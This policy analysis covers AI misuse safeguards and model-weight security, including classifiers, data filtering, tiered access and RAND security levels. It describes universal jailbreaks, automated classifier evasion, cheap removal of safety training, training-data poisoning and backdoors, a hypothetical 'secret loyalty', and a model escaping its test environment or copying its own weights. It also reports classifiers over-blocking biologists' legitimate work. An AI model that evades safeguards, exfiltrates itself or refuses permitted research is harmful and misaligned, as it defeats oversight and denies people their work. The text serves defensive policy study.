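*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found the same vagueness across the industry. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do better or worse in practice, but under a legal duty a regulator can enforce only the written text.

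A legal duty cannot rely for long on definitions that each developer writes for itself, though a voluntary policy can, since it guides only the company that wrote it. If two developers test similar models and only one finds that its model has crossed a threshold, that company bears the cost of stronger protection while its competitor gains customers. The regulator cannot tell whether the models differ or only the thresholds do. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both leave this problem unsolved because they let developers set their own thresholds, though the Code requires measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

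### Making biological evaluations comparable

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) is the most detailed attempt to fix this within existing law. It explains how developers could meet requirements that the Code of Practice sets out only in general terms. GovAI sees three obstacles to good oversight. Companies use different methods, baselines and report formats, so the AI Office cannot compare their results. Companies also concentrate on the version of a model released to the general public. Finally, the Office sees little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings, before or after release.

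GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritises five areas. It wants developers to report biological uplift in a standardised format, which is the priority closest to a common measure. It also wants them to link each capability threshold to a named response, so that the consequence of crossing it is known in advance. Its other priorities include reporting how well safeguards resist biological misuse, and setting up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release.

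The remaining priority is to evaluate trusted access, under which vetted organisations get a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Evaluating Fable with its safeguards on would reveal little about what a dishonest researcher could do with Mythos. The five cases from September involved scientists, the group these programmes serve, so evaluating trusted access deserves more attention than it has had.

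A standard format would let the AI Office see that one company measured uplift against 2021 tools and another against its competitors' models, but it would not determine how much uplift is too much. Some of the recommendations also depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. The Office has taken one step towards having its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Commission had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The Office could then run the same evaluation on every company's model.

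Any common measure will also have to keep pace with releases. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a rule requiring an eight-week trial before each release would either stop most releases or produce results about models that customers no longer use. A more workable rule might require quick standard tests for every model and, perhaps once a year, a full trial with a comparison group and enough participants.

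## Building in safeguards against misuse

Once a developer finds, or cannot rule out, that a model would help someone make a weapon, it has to add safeguards against that use. It can remove material from the training data, train the model to refuse, screen each request and answer, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and reserve the least restricted version for people it has vetted. Developers combine these measures because each one fails in some cases. Bengio and colleagues compare the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

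Layering safeguards helps only if they don't all miss the same attacks. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same attacks fool all of them, one in ten still gets through, and the three safeguards protect no better than one. A new layer therefore adds most when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones.

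### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of data filtering. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the full collection. For the others, a filter first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

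The filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for terms typical of hazardous biology and let through the roughly 91% that contained few or none. A small classifier then assessed the remaining documents by their meaning. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. In the last phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the two stages together removed 5.0%, because the classifier labeled nearly half of the documents caught by the word list as harmless.

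The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice biology test, which covers material that is harmless but close to dangerous knowledge. They first had to repair the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the repaired test, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one. In a version that did not display the answer options together, they did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

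The more important finding is that the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful topic. It quickly lost its effect even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting a model to its own business could disable that safeguard by accident.

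O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more. They expect the real obstacle to be a shortage of good training material. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

Filtering does not stop a model from using documents a user supplies. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other. However, none of the defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document gets less extra help from a model that reads it back. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a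 project that involves interpreting and combining dozens of papers, which the best current models do well.

The models in the experiment were also very small by current standards, and nobody had trained them to hold a conversation or work through a long problem. The results are good evidence that filtering removes knowledge from models of that size, but they are weak evidence about frontier models, which might work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning. Several leading companies had said by August 2025 that they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

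### Biological models

Filtering matters even more for biological design tools, because their makers often publish the weights. Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute released in February 2025, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life. Its developers left out of that data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As they intended, the model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect the proteins of human viruses. EvolutionaryScale similarly left viral sequences out of the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

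The exclusion was partly reversible. In November 2025, James Black and colleagues reported that they had further trained a version of Evo 2 on a modest collection of sequences from viruses that infect people. This improved its predictions about human viruses that were in neither the original nor the added training data. The recovered ability was limited, and predicting features of a known virus falls far short of designing a working one. But it took far less data to weaken this safeguard than the language models in *Deep Ignorance* had withstood.

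One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on attackers having to pay experts to write a training set, which is unnecessary for genomes. Scientists deposit viral sequences in free public databases, already in the format a DNA model needs. Evo 2 was also trained on viruses that infect bacteria, and some of what it learned may carry over to the viruses left out of its training data. Filtering a biological model's training data therefore raises the skill an attacker needs but does not put the capability out of reach.

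### Training the model to refuse

After a model has learned from its training data, developers train it to behave as they want. In the most common method, people rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. Developers also invent attacks, or collect them from testers, and train the model to resist them. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and every major developer uses it.

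Refusal training fails in two ways. First, raters are inconsistent and cannot cover every situation, so the model learns only an approximate line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Second, the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and an unusual request may not trigger a refusal. In 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude protected only by its refusal training against 10,000 model-written attack prompts, and 86% of them succeeded.

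That figure is for prompts written as attacks. Refusal training works much better against people who ask plainly for something dangerous, and they may well be most of the people with bad intentions. A refusal may be enough to make them give up. But a developer could not responsibly rely on refusal training against anyone prepared to look up a jailbreak.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited content, and uses a model to generate many example conversations of both kinds. It trains the classifiers on these examples and a large pool of harmless ones. The original system had one classifier that checked the request and another that checked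 the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

On the 10,000 attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers did better than the prepared prompts. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and four people got answers to all eight. At least one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because a weapons project needs many answers, and an attacker who had to invent a new trick for each might give up.

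The first system also added about 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix both problems and a design flaw. A classifier that checks only the request or only the answer can miss harm that is obvious when the two are read together, so the new classifiers check each answer alongside its request.

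To save money, the researchers then put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. In their final version, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harm in the numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make a decision. The probe and the full classifier make different mistakes more often than two ordinary classifiers do, so they are less likely to miss the same harmful content.

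Anthropic paid outside testers to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the table, a serious breach means that a single method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (first design = 100) |
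| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and answer read separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Answer read together with request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first system added 23% to the cost of running a model and the last adds roughly 1%, so a developer could no longer argue that screening is too expensive. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks. The original system refused 0.38% of traffic, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the new design, perhaps a different threshold for refusal.

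The gain in security is probably real but hard to measure from so few breaches. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious breaches. Testers found one, which could easily be luck, and the last three designs are too close to rank. The testers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Those hours amount to about one person's working year, which a government programme or a wealthy group could easily exceed. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

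Attackers who evade a model's safety classifiers may also get less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. When attackers disguised the text to avoid the classifiers, its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

All these results come from the company that sells the model. The UK AI Security Institute provides the best independent check. It reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them had become much more work. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In February 2026 the institute's researchers described an automated attack that got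 past Anthropic's classifiers and one of OpenAI's. The attack set off the classifiers many times before it succeeded, and the researchers recommended that developers look for patterns across requests as well as judging each one separately.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless conversations, because malicious ones are so rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people seeking help with a weapon. If the classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, about the rate in Anthropic's final system, it will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones each day.

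- It catches 95 malicious conversations and misses 5.
- It also flags about 5,000 harmless ones.
- Of the 5,095 flagged conversations, fewer than 2% are malicious.

The developer could make the classifier stricter. If it then caught 99 of the 100 malicious conversations but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would stop four more attackers each day and turn away about 95,000 more innocent users. Human review would be an expensive fix. At ten minutes per conversation, even the original 5,095 flags would take over 100 full-time reviewers.

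A legal standard has to limit both the share of malicious requests that a safeguard classifier lets through (the miss rate) and the share of harmless requests it blocks (the false-alarm rate). A developer could meet a limit on the miss rate alone by blocking every question about biology, or a limit on the false-alarm rate alone by switching the classifier off.

Both rates also need careful definitions. A safeguard that misses 5% of attempts gives an attacker with ten independent tries about a 40% chance of at least one success. A miss rate is therefore more useful when published with the amount of effort the testers put in, which the institute reports as hours of expert time. A false-alarm rate averaged over all users can obscure a concentration of refusals in one subject. If biology makes up 1% of the conversations in the example and accounts for all the false alarms, the classifier blocks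 about one biology conversation in twenty, while the published rate is still 0.05%.

### Monitoring accounts

Developers can learn a lot about a user from repeated flags, but little from one. If false alarms fell at random in the example, an innocent person who had 20 conversations in a month would have about a 1% chance of being flagged once and a 1-in-20,000 chance of being flagged more than once. Someone who kept testing the limits of a classifier would collect flags quickly. Developers therefore keep records by account and can warn, suspend or ban a user whose requests form a pattern. OpenAI has said it may also inform the police in the worst cases.

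False alarms fall more often on people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. A virologist who has about 20 conversations a month, one in 20 of which sets off the classifier, would get about one flag a month for doing her job. After a year, her record would look worse than a cautious attacker's. Account monitoring works much better if the developer knows who its users are, but many people would reasonably see that as an intrusion.

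Monitoring can also fail when an attacker spreads requests over several accounts or several companies' models. When a business builds a model into its own app, the model's developer may see only the business and not the person typing. Monitoring is also often too late to prevent harm, because suspending an account does not take back the answers it has already received. The five cases of concerning research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show that developers catch some serious users, but not what share they catch. Anthropic has published a miss rate for classifiers, but no developer appears to have published one for account monitoring.

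### Tiered access for vetted researchers

If safeguards block work that vaccine researchers need to do, an AI developer can offer them a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers a protected version of a model, Fable, and a less restricted one, Mythos. It began this arrangement in June 2026 with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers got access first, in collaboration with the US government. By November, Anthropic had extended the arrangement to biomedical research.

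Vetting allows the developer to set stricter limits for the general public, because experts have another route to access. It also concentrates the risk in a group that has the skill to use what the model provides. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. He died before trial, so no court tested the case. He would have passed a check of institutional affiliation, so a developer should still monitor vetted users and lift only the restrictions that would prevent their work.

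O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of tiered access that would make use of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use hazardous material supplied to it. A developer could train one model without the material and keep the material in a separate database. Vetted users would get the model connected to the database, and everyone else would get the model alone. Since the public version would never have learned the material, jailbreaking it would reveal less. Nobody seems to have tried this with a frontier model, and it would work only as well as the filter.

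Someone other than the developer could also decide who gets access to a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access, administered by national AI safety institutes or a standards body. Anyone could use and download models with only the capabilities needed for education. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models under conditions, such as registration and records of use, that become stricter as capability increases. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could download them. A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply.

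The proposal addresses a real problem, since a developer that vets customers also profits from approving them. But it would require everyone to apply for access to any frontier model, even people who want help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic's approach is less drastic because it restricts one part of what the model can do and leaves the rest open to everyone. Governments already do this narrower kind of vetting. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people with access. Developers could use a similar check instead of each inventing its own.

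### What over-blocking costs biology and chemistry

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much strict safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness. When one of its classifiers fires, Fable usually hands the request to an older, less capable Claude model. This is less disruptive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer and loses only what the newer model would have added. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

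A false-alarm rate averaged over all users can hide a near-total loss of access for one profession, as it did for biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model at first blocked almost all biology queries, and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Because most people seldom ask about biology, the overall rate could still be low.

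Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, with the largest effect on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a laboratory result means. That figure measures only how often the safeguard fires, so a regulator judging the trade-off would also need to know how many more harmful requests get through under the new rules.

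The remaining blocks are in virology and toxicology, where harmless and harmful work overlap most. As Constantin notes, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Chemists have the same difficulty when they ask, for example, how a new pesticide affects the nervous system. A better classifier can recognise more of the context, but an attacker can describe a dangerous request as ordinary research. Any protection will therefore cause some false alarms in these fields, and vetted access is the main way to reduce them for legitimate researchers.

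Researchers in small laboratories and poorer countries may find vetting hardest to pass, although they often face the most urgent outbreaks. Nobody has measured how much research is delayed by over-blocking. The harm is real but spread over many projects, so it is easy to overlook beside a possible catastrophe.

### What remains after the weights are public

Most of these layers depend on the developer's servers. Once people can download the weights, they can run the model themselves and leave out any of those layers they do not want.

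| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After release of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | Removes knowledge, though users can supply documents | Survives, but retraining can restore some of what is missing |
| Refusal training | Stops plain requests, and fails against many prepared attacks | Easily removed |
| Classifiers | Stop most attacks, at a low running cost | Users can simply not run them |
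| Account monitoring | Catches some patterns that single checks miss | Gone, because there are no accounts |
| Tiered access | As reliable as the vetting | Ends with the first copy that anyone can download |

Removing a model's refusals costs little. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model for under $200 of computing. Hosted models are also vulnerable when developers let customers retrain them, as some do, but the developer can inspect that training and withdraw the retrained model.

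A safety test of the original model is weak evidence about the modified copies that people will make from it. Toh and Jain argue that the most important test before an open release is whether the safeguards survive deliberate retraining. This is a sensible requirement, and *Deep Ignorance* shows that developers can run this test. At present, only filtering the training data has much chance of passing, and it may not have much chance for biological models. A developer whose unfiltered model is dangerous can filter the data and train again, or keep the model hosted instead of releasing its weights.

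### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The announcement came three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, which remains on sale.

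In January, Anthropic had called its classifiers practical and effective for models in commercial use. The two positions are compatible because the protection a model needs depends on what it can do. Anthropic's tests covered Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which are far less capable than its 2026 models. If a model saves an expert a few days, a filter that takes a year of skilled effort to bypass may be good enough. If the model could replace the expert, the same filter would not be.

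The pause is the clearest case so far of a developer treating its safeguards as a condition for release, as the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to do. But a voluntary pause is fragile, because Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough and loses revenue while its competitors remain free to release. "Improve" could mean fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both, so a binding version of this rule would need to specify rates for both.

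### Requiring a method or a result

For a hosted model that has crossed a capability threshold, a law can require three of these layers by name: screening of both requests and answers, records that let the developer notice patterns across an account, and identity checks before anyone gets a version with fewer safeguards. Leading developers already do all three in some form, and Anthropic's figures suggest that screening now costs little. Inspectors can also confirm each one easily. The requirement would mostly affect companies that have dangerous models and have chosen not to use these safeguards.

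The law should define how strong these measures must be by the results they achieve. For example, it could require that independent experts find no universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours, and that the safeguard block no more than a stated share of ordinary questions from working biologists and chemists. The UK institute's results suggest that such a test can distinguish a weak system from a stronger one. Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether the right number of hours is 50 or 5,000, but it should rise as models become more capable.

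A legal duty to use refusal training would add little, because every major developer already does it and the duty would not distinguish models that withstand attacks from models whose safeguards fail immediately. The evidence for filtering training data is strong for small language models, thin for frontier ones and discouraging for biological ones, so a general duty to filter would be premature. For open-weight models above a threshold, the law could require that the dangerous capability stay absent after a stated amount of retraining, and let developers choose how to achieve this.

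A technique named in law can quickly become outdated. A law passed in early 2025 that copied the best system of the day would have required one classifier for requests and another for answers. By January 2026, it would have obliged Anthropic to keep a design that cost nearly thirty times as much to run as its replacement and, in the company's own tests, let more attacks through.

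## Protecting model weights from theft and tampering

Classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access run on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without any of them. Stealing a hosted model therefore has much the same effect as publishing it, at least for the thief and anyone the thief shares it with, so ordinary computer security is part of preventing misuse.

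Software rules apply better to theft than to misuse by customers, because the attacker is again an intruder and the developer has its own reasons to keep intruders out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only for the computing needed to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

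The size of model weights helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the developer lets only 1 megabyte per second leave the machines that hold them, copying the weights would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Such a limit is harder to apply to a model that serves the public. A model that answers a billion requests a day with 2,000 characters each sends out 2 terabytes of text daily, as much data as the weights contain. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about limiting output. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

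### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND defined one security level (SL) for each class and generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it stops. Each level also includes the defences from all lower levels.

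| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
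| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Weights protected even while in use, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The software framework appears at SL2, so a developer that only followed good software practice would probably stop there. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 addresses them mainly by reducing how many people can access the weights and controlling what those people can do. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

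Confidential computing is an important measure at SL4. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights before using them, and someone who controls the computer can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps the weights in protected memory that even the operating system cannot read. The hardware can also produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code, as Anthropic explains in a paper on running models this way. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

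The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 would be enough against anyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a determined major state. A law requiring SL3 would therefore rest on much firmer agreement than one requiring SL5. RAND calls the lists a rough tool for calibration, not a complete standard.

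The lists also go out of date. RAND scored the attacks as they stood in 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High on the company's scale of cyberattack capability. A criminal group with such a model might manage attacks that once took a state's resources. A legal duty would therefore stay useful longer if it specified the attacker to be stopped instead of copying RAND's controls.

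### Leaks so far

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irretrievably. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks began with people who had legitimate access, so neither required a break-in. Neither model was capable enough to be much use to someone making a weapon.

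Public cases are a poor guide to how often states steal weights. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such attackers often go undetected for years.

Thieves may also want the methods behind a model. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this know-how, which is harder to guard because people can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. The know-how matters less than the weights for mass-casualty misuse. A rival company can use a training method, but a small group planning an attack would still need the data, the staff and an enormous amount of computing to train a model.

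### Building towards SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 and published its first draft standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge.

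The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Data above that limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Staff with the most sensitive access go through deep vetting, and nobody enters the most secure areas alone.

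Several parts of the design depend on protections that nobody can yet supply. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state attacker. If the links cannot, training one model across several sites may become impractical.

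A model on an isolated network cannot answer questions from the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, so that it earns more by using them internally than by selling access. Their draft therefore fits an unreleased model better than one with millions of customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of the remaining problem with a plan for facilities that only run finished models. It says these can be built to SL5 today with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. It recommends them for national security and emergency response, which are narrower uses than serving the public.

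Official standards are less advanced, and regulators do not yet have a finished government standard to cite. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies the main threats. Its comment period ended in September 2026. The draft is voluntary, is meant to prepare for later guidelines, and covers only the computing environment, leaving out buildings, suppliers and staff. Speakers at a NIST workshop in July also presented the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from the US government's AI standards centre, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026).

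*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's priorities with help from more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, which no developer can provide, ranks first in importance. Confidential computing ranks fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranks eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could expand its market.

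### What developers say they have reached

Developers publish little that would let an outsider rate their security on RAND's scale. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put its ASL-3 security standard in place with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states or the most sophisticated insiders, which puts it near SL3. The company assessed itself, and the announcement predates all of its 2026 models.

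Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for a model that crosses its threshold for help with CBRN weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 seems low for the weapons threshold, since both known leaks came from people with access. An example framework that METR wrote for a hypothetical developer sets SL3 as the minimum.

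Nobody seems to have been claiming to meet SL5 in March 2026. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the task force, whose stated mission is to give developers the option of reaching that level in the coming years.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and secret loyalties

An attacker can also change a model without stealing it. Security specialists call protection against unauthorised changes "integrity". Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets much less attention than secrecy or reliability. Customers notice an outage at once, and a company that loses its weights loses a valuable asset, but sales of a model with a hidden change can continue as normal.

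Tampering can take the form of sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, or subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. The simplest form of subversion is a political slant, which testers can also find fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the trigger were a random string of ten lower-case letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester trying a million every second would need more than four years to go through them all.

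Backdoors can enable weapons misuse because an attacker can use one to switch off a safeguard. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator created such a backdoor, working alone and without breaking into any system. He placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then exploit that text to get past the model's refusals.

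Poisoning also takes little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. If each document had 1,000 tokens, all 250 would make up one in 80 million tokens of a 20-trillion-token training set. The models were small, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. The result is good evidence that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor with few documents, but weaker evidence about whether a complicated one would survive a frontier developer's later training.

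The most serious threat, still hypothetical, is a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and skill for this, but that later models may acquire them.

They recommend four kinds of defence:

- secure the computers used for training, with tamper-proof logs and controls on insiders
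- filter the training data and record where it came from
- examine the finished model, both by testing its behaviour and by studying its weights
- monitor it in use and block harmful actions, on the assumption that the other checks may have missed something.

They consider all four underdeveloped. Securing the training computers overlaps heavily with preventing theft, so a developer that works towards SL3 also gets part of this protection. Securing the computers would not have stopped Pliny, because his text arrived with the ordinary training data. To guard against that, a developer needs data records and filters. Software makers already have simpler versions of these for components from outside suppliers.

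A model may itself become an insider threat. If it can break out of its test environment, as the OpenAI agent did before the Hugging Face break-in, it might also try to copy its own weights or interfere with the training of its successor. Thiergart and colleagues include this danger in their threat model and expect many of the same defences to help, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

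### What the laws require for weights

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed rules. A developer must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including, at a minimum, non-state outsiders and insiders. The Code does not set a RAND level, but that minimum resembles SL3. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks, limits on output and regular simulated attacks. It also includes checking training data for signs of tampering and isolating models that might try to copy themselves to outside systems.

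The rules give developers some flexibility. Confidential computing is required only "as appropriate", and developers may phase in protection as a model's capabilities grow. They may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. However, a developer must explain in its report to the AI Office how its measures meet its goal and how far they follow outside guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance, so a voluntary scale now has a role in enforcement.

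The American laws require much less. The Illinois General Assembly requires a developer's framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". California's SB 53 uses the same wording, which covers both theft and tampering. Developers must follow the practices they describe, but neither state sets a minimum, so a developer that described SL1 and kept to it would comply.

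The Illinois and California laws both count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a theft therefore need not report it as one while the thief is still working out how to use the model, when a warning would help most. A publicly listed developer may have to tell investors before it tells the state's emergency agency. Under the EU Code, the theft of weights is reportable whether or not anyone has been hurt.

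### Cost, delay and which attackers matter

Market incentives do more to encourage protection of model weights than other safeguards, because a developer loses its own property when someone steals a model. But Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that these incentives will not be enough. A developer considers the loss of its investment but has little reason to consider the harm to other people.

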